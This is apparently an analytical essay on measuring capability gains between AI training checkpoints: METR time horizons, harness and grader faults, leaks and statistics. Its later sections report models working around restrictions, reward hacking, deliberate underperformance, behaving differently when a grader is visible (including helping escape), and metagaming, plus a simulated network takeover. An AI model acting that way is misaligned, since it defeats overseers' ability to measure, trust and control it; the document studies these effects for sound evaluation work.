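On 8 May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If one checkpoint had a true horizon of 20 hours and a later one 60, METR could have reported "at least 16 hours" for both, and the developer would not have seen the improvement. The 80% horizon was about 4 hours on the chart reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, well within the suite's range. A developer could track that number for longer, although it measures progress on easier work.

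METR (2026) had already said in its February progress report that even the expanded suite was nearly saturated and that it would have to design longer tasks. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did not consider robust. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

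According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended work. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR had the models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

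Longer tasks let the scale measure more capable models. The judgement tasks are valuable because RL has mostly improved models on work that a program can check, and a suite made only of such work may overstate how broadly a checkpoint has improved. But when METR's own staff have to grade the answers, as with the evaluation designs, the test becomes even harder to repeat every few days.

### Two checkpoints on one simulation

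Another approach is to run a single long task many times. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI built it because a real attack requires a long chain of skills, which its usual security exercises test only in isolation, even at expert level.

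AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on this simulation. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the earlier one completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and from about 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.37 by a two-sided Fisher exact test, so these counts alone do not establish a gain.

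If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the results still give the newer checkpoint about a 90% chance of being the better one. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of AISI's network simulations, according to The Decoder, which makes a real improvement more likely. A developer could reasonably act on this evidence when deciding whether to tighten security, but it isn't strong enough to support a claim that two weeks of training doubled the success rate.

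To settle this, AISI would need a much larger test, with more than 40 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. The Decoder describes a chart of AISI's results that extends to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 80 attempts across two checkpoints could use up to 8 billion tokens. Even a clear difference would apply only to this simulation, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

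Measuring partial progress gives more information than the completion rate from the same attempts. The chart shows how many of the 32 steps a model has completed as it uses more tokens. Suppose two checkpoints each failed all ten attempts, but one completed 12 steps on average and the other 18, with a standard deviation of 5 steps between attempts. Both completion rates would be zero, but the difference in steps would be about 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence of a gain.

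The curve over tokens can also help explain a gain. If the older checkpoint was still completing steps when its tokens ran out, a larger allowance might have let it catch up. If it stopped progressing long before, it was probably stuck on something that the newer checkpoint can get past. If the newer checkpoint leads early but the curves meet later, this suggests that it has mainly become more efficient.

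Step counts also have limits. Steps differ in difficulty, so going from 10 to 12 steps may reflect a larger gain in capability than going from 4 to 10. The steps in one attempt depend on each other, so ten attempts provide ten independent observations, not 320. The count can't rise once an attempt completes all 32 steps, so it is most useful while complete successes are rare.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

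Critics doubt that the hours METR reports correspond to hours of real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and the human timings come from a small, biased sample. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. If the same ratio applied to a 16-hour task, someone who knew the code would finish it in about one to three hours.

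These objections matter less when comparing two checkpoints, as long as performance improves at the same rate on tidy and messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. That result is from early 2025, and newer data from real use are less reassuring.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents inside the company complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for each month, with each time range represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to about 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes because the curve became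 flatter. These 80% figures are rough because they lie far outside the range of the data, but Naam also gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes from similar data published by Google.

Naam compares these numbers with estimates based on a general capability index, in which about five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and he concludes that charts like METR's badly misrepresent what AI can do. Part of the gap is a difference in units, because METR times people who are new to the code. If that accounts for a factor of 5 to 18, as in METR's own repository, the estimate is still two to seven times OpenAI's figure. Messier tasks or errors in estimating how long the work would take a person could explain the rest.

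Measuring success in real use takes little extra work, and the tasks are realistic. But it has the same weakness as Cursor's live traffic for comparing models, because the tasks change along with the model. OpenAI reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for its inference and serving systems. If monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of a workload made up of only these two tasks, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any change in the model.

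### A long-running model at OpenAI

Some of the gain on long tasks comes from persistence. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, although o1's failures were on harder tasks. RL that taught a model like o1 to keep trying could lengthen its time horizon even if it got no better at any single step.

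Greater persistence also changes which behaviour needs to be tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI gave some staff monitored access, the model took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not captured. Earlier models stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI then paused access to the model.

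In one case, the model worked for an hour before it got past a restriction that earlier models had given up on. A test with a 30-minute limit would have recorded the same result for all of them. In other cases, each action looked acceptable individually and only the whole sequence showed what the model was working towards, so a grader that judged actions one at a time could have passed them all. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long attempts, which short tests can't detect even when repeated.

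OpenAI then turned the failures it observed into new adversarial tests. It reports, without giving figures, that improving the model's results on these tests also led to safer behaviour in actual use, which is some evidence that the tests measured the right thing. A developer who uses incidents this way should keep some of them out of training for testing.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the model's whole course of action and can pause it. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity.

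OpenAI notes that a replay won't always produce the same behaviour, because of randomness and because it can't reconstruct the environment perfectly. If a model misbehaves in one of five attempts at a task, three replays will show no misbehaviour about half the time, even if the safeguards have no effect. A developer comparing checkpoints would need many replays, including some with the old checkpoint, to tell whether the newer one behaves better or just differed by chance.

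### Cheaper substitutes

The prepared starting states that testers use for milestones can also save the cost of running whole tasks. In a 20-hour task, testers could prepare the files and notes that a good agent would have after 10 hours and test only the second half. But the chance of finishing the whole task is

P(finish) = P(reach the midpoint) × P(finish from the state the model reached)

and the cheaper test measures the chance of finishing from the state the testers prepared. Suppose a checkpoint reaches the midpoint half the time and finishes 80% of the prepared cases. The estimate for the whole task is 40%. If the model's own notes are so disorganised that it would finish only half the cases it reaches by itself, the true figure is 25%. A later checkpoint that learned to keep better notes would improve on the full task and show no gain on the shortened one.

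Starting midway can also reveal behaviour that full runs rarely or never show. AISI tested several models for a kind of misbehaviour in safety research and found no cases of a model starting it unprompted. But when testers placed the models in situations where the misbehaviour was already under way, most of them continued it in a small fraction of cases. The second test shows what a model may do once it is in that situation, but not how often it would reach it.

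Another option is to run only short tasks and use the curve to estimate performance on long ones. In the earlier table, a doubled horizon adds 6 points on one-hour tasks and 15 on eight-hour tasks, so detecting it takes about two and a half times as many attempts on the one-hour tasks. If an attempt's running time is proportional to the time a human needs for the task, the one-hour tasks still take only about a third as much total running time as the eight-hour tasks.

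The saving depends on the slope staying the same, and OpenAI's internal figures suggest that it may not. If the developer also has to estimate the slope, small errors in the measured pass rates cause large errors in the estimated horizon. The checkpoint with an 8-hour horizon should pass about 86% of one-hour tasks and 77% of two-hour tasks. If the measured rates were 88% and 75%, the curve would give a horizon of about 4.7 hours. At 84% and 79%, it would give nearly 32 hours. Short tasks also can't test whether the model still retains its instructions after several hours.

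Shorter time limits also save money, but they penalise persistence, which may be the main thing RL has changed. On a fixed budget, a developer could run short tasks and partial-progress tests on every checkpoint it evaluates, and full-length tasks on a few checkpoints chosen in advance, with enough attempts to make the results useful. When a full-length result arrives two weeks later, the developer can compare it with the same checkpoint's scores on the cheaper tests. If those scores rose between two such checkpoints but success on the full-length tasks did not, the developer would know to stop relying on the cheaper tests.

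## Score changes caused by the evaluation

A fair comparison between checkpoints tested weeks apart requires the test to stay the same, but over a long run it often changes. Engineers update the harness, move the tests to other machines, repair faulty tasks and correct the scoring formulas. Any of these can change a score even if the model's weights are the same.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports the model's results in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long (compaction). GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard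 harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The table compares the harnesses at the same setting, in percent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
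| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

Reasoning effort changes the score a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. Oddly, the model did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. A developer can't convert old scores to a new harness by adding a fixed number of points, because the gap between these two harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points depending on effort.

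OpenAI had already investigated the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with this result.

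OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained. RL under these conditions could teach a model to rely on that reasoning more and more. If so, a harness that discards it would lower the scores of later checkpoints more than those of earlier ones, and the developer would underestimate the model's progress.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%, so the like-for-like gain is 55 points instead of 92. Comparing the two models in the Provider Adapter would require a score for Sol on the same games as Astra, but Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games.

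### Machine resources, time and tokens

The score of an agent that writes and runs code also depends on the computer it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six levels of computing resources, with the same harness and tasks. At the strictest level, the system shut down a task's container (the isolated environment it runs in) as soon as the task used more than the benchmark's recommended allocation. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher at the most generous level, which had no cap, than at the strictest.

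Fewer crashes explain only part of why scores rise with more memory. Tripling the recommended allocation cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the noise because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the success rate by almost 4. The extra memory let the agent use approaches that don't work under a tight limit. On one statistics task, some models start by installing the standard Python data-science packages, which uses up a small memory allowance before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. If RL changes which approach a model tries first, the score may change under one memory limit but not under another.

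The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of gaps under 3 points unless the configurations are documented and match. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but they did not measure this variation.

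As responses grow during RL, a fixed limit on time or tokens can cut off more of a later checkpoint's attempts. In November 2025, the research institute Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, because models were increasingly running out of tokens. It then reran a selection of recent strong models, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

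Network failures can also be scored as wrong answers. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on 48 problems from Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, eight attempts had connection errors, and the scoring rules generally counted such attempts as wrong. The model scored 2%, but could have scored up to 17 percentage points higher without those errors.

A developer can catch many of these faults by retesting a model whose score is already known. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reproduced OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4 before evaluating other models on a newer coding test. During a training run, the developer can retest an old checkpoint. If its score on an unchanged test moves by more than chance would explain, something in the set-up has changed.

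### Faulty tasks and graders

Suppose a model really solves a share s of the tasks, the grader rejects a share r of correct solutions, and it accepts a share w of wrong ones. Then

observed score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)w

Grader errors make progress look smaller if their rates are the same for both checkpoints. When the grader rejects a fraction r of correct answers and accepts a fraction w of wrong ones, the observed gain is the true gain multiplied by (1 − r − w). With r at 20% and w at 10%, a true rise from 40% to 50% appears as a rise from 38% to 45%. If the developer repairs the grader between the two tests, the same rise appears as 38% to 50%, and 5 of those 12 percentage points come from the repair.

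Epoch AI corrected much of its FrontierMath benchmark in 2026. In May, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. A developer could have used either version to see which of two models was better, but one who compared a score from the old version with a score from the new one would have mistaken the effect of the corrections for an improvement in the model.

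Epoch AI made an earlier, smaller correction in January 2026, after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch could regrade saved answers. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch had to run the corrected problem again. GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 got both problems right, which is worth about 4 percentage points on a set of 48. Epoch reran only models that had scored above 10%, which saves money. Applying the same rule to a series of checkpoints would make the rise in scores slightly too steep, because weak early checkpoints could not gain from the correction.

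Coding benchmarks are hard to grade because a bug can have many valid fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The most common fault was a test that required details of the original fix. In one problem, the hidden tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers only one of the three bugs that the tests check.

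The 138 problems were the hardest for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If those were impossible and all the others were sound, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best score had reached 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. Flaws in the benchmark probably caused some of that slowdown.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. Pass rates on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents under human supervision found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 34.1%. In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong had independently judged 15–24% of the cases unsolvable.

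The top score of 80.3% shows that models were passing some of these broken tasks. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only 66% to 73%, depending on the review, so at least 8 to 14 points of the top score must come from tasks the reviewers considered broken. One reason is that some tests let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the issue the engineers named most often, while the agents found it in only 4.1%. The simple formula no longer holds if training changes how often a model benefits from such gaps in the tests, for instance because it has learned to look for them.

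### Leaked test material

A model can also pass a faulty or difficult task because the answer was in its training data. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public software projects, which model developers also use for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter that isn't in the task description, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score rose over six months.

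To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. This shows that they had seen some of the material, but the test didn't measure how much that affected their scores.

A leak of test material into the pretraining data matters less when comparing two checkpoints from the same RL run, because both were pretrained on the same text. It can still affect the comparison if RL makes the later checkpoint better at using memorized text. RL tasks can introduce new leaks, especially if the developer builds its environments from the same public projects as the test. Answers can also leak during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation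 company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

Comparing results on public and private tasks is a common check, but the outcome can be ambiguous. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that excluding them generally changed models' 50% time horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench's research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at two of these tasks, while its predecessor had succeeded in none of its attempts at one and a quarter of its attempts at the other.

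METR suspects that this result, which looks like a leak, arose because a handful of tasks had a large influence. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model also did well on other tasks of the same type. A developer with the same problem could write new private tasks that closely resemble the public ones. If the later checkpoint's advantage largely disappears on the new tasks, a leak becomes the more likely explanation.

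### Saturation

A test stops measuring progress when models solve nearly all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The set has 43 problems, so the model failed about one, and a later checkpoint could gain at most about 2 points. Saturation also depends on the harness. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's scores at different effort settings differ by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but only by about 3 with the Provider Adapter.

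Removing the solved tasks makes the test useful again, but it can also lower the score while the model improves. Mean reward can fall in the same way when easy tasks drop out of training.

### A correction to METR's formula

Scores can change even when nobody reruns a task. Until March 2026, the software that fits METR's time-horizon curves included a penalty on steep ones, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR.

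The effect is largest for strong models, because their horizon depends on extrapolating the curve from tasks they mostly pass. Suppose a model passes 86% of one-hour tasks. The curve falls to 50% at about 8 hours with a slope of 0.6, and at almost 10 hours with a flatter slope of 0.55. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizon. The mistake therefore exaggerated the gap between weak and strong models, and would have made checkpoints that improved during a run appear to improve faster than they did.

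The corrected formula can still give a lower 50% horizon when a model's results improve. METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, so removing them makes it steeper and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A checkpoint that had only stopped making careless mistakes could therefore appear to have become worse at long tasks.

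In METR's tests, one slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. A shared slope would also remove much of the problem when comparing checkpoints. Refitting takes little compute if the developer has kept the result of every attempt, and it should always include both the old checkpoints and the new one.

### Both checkpoints on both tests

If the test changes during a run, the developer can run both the old and new checkpoints on both versions of the test to separate the effect of the test change from the effect of training. Here is an illustrative case, with scores in percent.

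| | Old test | New test | Effect of the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| New checkpoint | 43 | 55 | 12 |
| Effect of training | 3 | 5 | |

A developer who compared only the old checkpoint's score on the old test with the new checkpoint's score on the new test would report a rise of 15 points. Training accounts for 3 of those points when measured on the old test, or 5 when measured on the new one. Running both checkpoints on both tests takes two extra runs, because two of the four results already exist when the test changes.

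The two estimates can differ for several reasons. If a fifth of the old test's tasks were impossible and the new version repairs them, scores of 40 and 43 would become 50 and about 54, which would explain most of the differences in the table. The new test may also contain more tasks at the level where the model is improving, or the new checkpoint may make better use of a new harness. A leak of the old tasks into training would have the opposite effect, making the gain on the old test too large. Part of the difference may also be chance.

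If the new test fixes known faults, the 5-point estimate is better. If it differs mainly in content, neither estimate is more correct, and the developer should report both. Averaging them gives 4 points but hides how much the gain depends on the test's content.

For example, METR's time horizon estimates changed when it switched test suites in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 50% horizons on both suites. OpenAI's o3 went from 94 to 121 minutes and GPT-5 from 138 to 214. Comparing o3 on the old suite with GPT-5 on the new one would suggest a 2.3-fold improvement, but GPT-5's horizon is about 1.5 times o3's on the old suite and 1.8 times on the new one. The ratio between Claude Opus 4.5 and a November 2023 version of GPT-4 grew even more, from 34 to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

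METR replaced its testing software at the same time, so the change reflects both the new tasks and the new software. To separate the two, METR ran some models on the same tasks in both systems. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in the old system and 78 in the new one. On the new tasks, it was 116 minutes in the old system and 119 in the new one. The software therefore explains little of o3's rise, most of which came from the new tasks or from chance.

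### Comparing the results task by task

When two checkpoints attempt the same tasks, the developer can compare them on each task instead of comparing only the averages. For each of n tasks, let d be the new checkpoint's score minus the old one's. The average of d is the gain, and its standard error is

SE = s_d / √n

where s_d is the standard deviation of d across tasks. Comparing two averages as if they came from separate sets of tasks gives √(SE_old² + SE_new²), which is usually larger.

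Suppose an old and a new checkpoint each attempt the same 400 tasks once. Both solve 180, both fail 160, the new one alone solves 40, and the old one alone solves 20, so the success rate rises from 50% to 55%. Treating the two averages as unrelated gives the difference a standard error of 3.5 points, so a 5-point gain could easily be chance. Pairing the results by task gives a standard error of 1.9 points, and the gain is 2.6 times that error. Without pairing, the developer would need more than three times as many tasks to get the same precision.

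Pairing helps because some tasks are harder than others for both checkpoints. This variation makes each average score uncertain, but it largely cancels in the difference between them. METR used paired tests to compare its two software systems and found that o3 scored significantly higher in the old one. The confidence intervals for the two time horizons, 49 to 171 minutes and 39 to 150 minutes, overlap too much to show this difference.

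The randomness of the attempts doesn't cancel when the developer subtracts one score from another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Averaging several attempts at each task before taking the difference reduces this noise. If many tasks are near-copies, the developer should average the differences within each group of similar tasks before averaging across groups, because 20 versions of one task provide much less information than 20 different tasks.

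In the illustrative case above, if the gains of 3 and 5 points each had a standard error of 1.9 and the errors were independent, the 2-point difference between them would have a standard error of about 2.7. The developer would then have no good evidence that training had helped more on one test than on the other.

### Linking tests through shared tasks

Sometimes the old checkpoint is no longer available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, partly because some of the others were no longer public. A developer in this position can use anchor tasks, which appear unchanged in both versions of the test. METR's update removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and revised 53, so about 100 could serve as anchors.

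The simplest method is to compare the checkpoints on the anchors alone. Using the rest of the new test as well requires a model of how success depends on ability and difficulty, known as an item response model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. METR's time-horizon formula has the same form, but it uses the time humans take to do the task instead of difficulty, and it has a slope for each model instead of each task. The anchor tasks keep the same a and b in both versions, which puts all the other tasks on a common scale.

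Suppose a is 1 for every task and all the anchors are equally hard. The old checkpoint solved 50% of the anchors and the new one solves 62%, so its estimated ability is about 0.49 higher. The new checkpoint also solves 30% of a set of harder new tasks. The formula predicts that the old checkpoint would have solved about 21% of those, so the estimated gain on them is about 9 points.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch uses published scores to jointly estimate a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark and a single ability for each model. This puts two models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models connect them. For example, an easy benchmark from 2023 may link GPT-4 to a later model, and a harder benchmark may link that model to the newest one.

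A single index works well only if one number can describe a model's ability. Suppose a model's index would be 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software benchmarks alone. Naam's conversion equates about five points with one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so this six-point gap would be more than one doubling. If an RL run concentrates on software, the resulting checkpoint's index will depend on how many of the benchmarks used to test it are about software.

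Linking also assumes that the anchors are as hard for the new checkpoint as they were for the old one. This assumption fails if answers leak, and anchors are especially at risk because they are the oldest tasks in the test. If leaked answers raised the new checkpoint's score on the anchors from 62% to 70%, the old checkpoint's predicted score on the new tasks would fall from 21% to about 16%, and the estimated gain would grow from 9 points to 14. Changing the harness can cause the same kind of error. Anchors that both checkpoints always solve don't show how far apart the checkpoints are. Errors add up over a long chain of links, so rerunning the old checkpoint is better whenever the developer still has it.

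### Freezing a test or updating it

Developers could avoid most of these problems and keep scores comparable by never changing a test, but the test would gradually lose its relevance. Models would eventually solve most of the tasks, answers would leak, known faults would remain, and the harness would differ more and more from the one customers use. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

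Terminal-Bench's maintainers have chosen to keep updating the benchmark. For version 4.0, they removed eight tasks, including two because every recent model they considered always solved them and two because solutions had become public. They also repaired 19 tasks and raised the time limit to eight hours for every task, so that frontier models would rarely run out of time. Users can tell from the version number whether they can keep their old results. If the first number changes, they have to rerun the models. If only the second changes, they just have to regrade saved attempts, and if only the third changes, they can reuse the scores.

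Rerunning old checkpoints whenever a test changes is expensive. Terminal-Bench reports that a single leaderboard run used 6.5 billion tokens with Claude Opus 5 and 21.6 billion with Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who updates a test of this size every month could limit the cost by retesting only two or three old checkpoints each time and keeping a small set of tasks frozen. The developer would have to store the old containers and software along with the weights, because changing the environment changes the test. Once the model solves nearly all the frozen tasks, they can no longer show a gain, but they are still useful because a fall from 98% to 90% would show that the model has lost a skill or that something in the set-up has broken.

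## Score changes caused by the model's response to being tested

RL can change how a model responds to being tested, which can make comparisons between checkpoints misleading even when the test, harness and machines stay the same. A later checkpoint may have learned to exploit a weak grader, which raises its score without making it better at the task. It may also deliberately underperform, which lowers its score. If it recognises tests more often, the effect on its score depends on what it infers the test rewards. For example, it may check its work more carefully and score higher if it predicts hidden checks, or give wrong answers on purpose if it predicts that a high score will lead to restrictions.

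A model's response to being tested can change its score without making the result look unusual. Suppose a model's success rate when it tries rises from 50% to 56%, but it now fails on purpose in 10% of its attempts. The measured rate is then 50.4%, and the developer sees almost no progress.

### Exploiting the grader

A model can get a high score on a coding test without doing the task. It can edit the tests, find the expected answers, or write code that handles only the cases the grader checks. RL reinforces this reward hacking whenever the training grader accepts it, and the behavior can carry over to tests that weren't part of training.

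Evaluators have to decide how to score attempts in which they catch the model cheating. METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those attempts. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust, and two are far above its 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

Whether a model seems to have improved can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose two checkpoints each make 100 attempts at tasks that take people about 16 hours. The week-three checkpoint solves 40 honestly, cheats in 5 and fails 55. The week-six checkpoint solves 35 honestly, cheats in 25 and fails 40. The table gives their success rates in percent.

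| Cheating attempts count as | Week three | Week six | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| Nothing (left out) | 42 | 47 | +5 |
| Successes | 45 | 60 | +15 |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's capability if it could have done the task honestly. Leaving those attempts out assumes that the model would have succeeded on them as often as on the rest, which probably overestimates its capability, because cheating helps most on tasks the model can't do honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding gaps in a grader, an ability that is worrying in security work but that the test wasn't meant to measure.

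Converting success rates into time horizons magnifies the differences between them. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, the week-six rates of 35%, 47% and 60% on 16-hour tasks correspond to horizons of about 8, 14 and 26 hours. The highest horizon is about 3 times the lowest, but with a slope of 0.3 it would be about 11 times the lowest.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by removing the shortcut and rerunning both checkpoints on the repaired tasks. Unnoticed cheating would still affect the results, and a later checkpoint may cheat in ways that reviewers haven't seen.

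Whether a model cheats can also depend on how visible the grading is. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on many graded tasks. On ethics tests that involved no hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It would do both when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

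The same weights can therefore pass or fail a safety test depending on a detail of the set-up unrelated to the ethical question. The researchers chose the environments for their flaws, so the experiment can't show how strong the effect is in an ordinary production run. But a developer could measure the effect in its own checkpoints by running the same tasks with the grader visible and with it hidden. If the gap between the two scores grows from week three to week six, the later model depends more on whether it sees a grader.

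### Evaluation awareness and metagaming in o3

A model can also reason about a grader it doesn't see. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks this reasoning through part of the training of OpenAI's o3. Bronson Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Jenny Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

They distinguish evaluation awareness from metagaming. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. They looked in particular for cases where the model recognised a test of its alignment, that is, of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Metagaming is broader and covers any reasoning about how the task is graded, rewarded or overseen that goes beyond the scenario the model has been given. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move using knowledge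 from outside the game. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and its guesses about the grader can be wrong. For example, a model that obeys an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it never thinks about tests.

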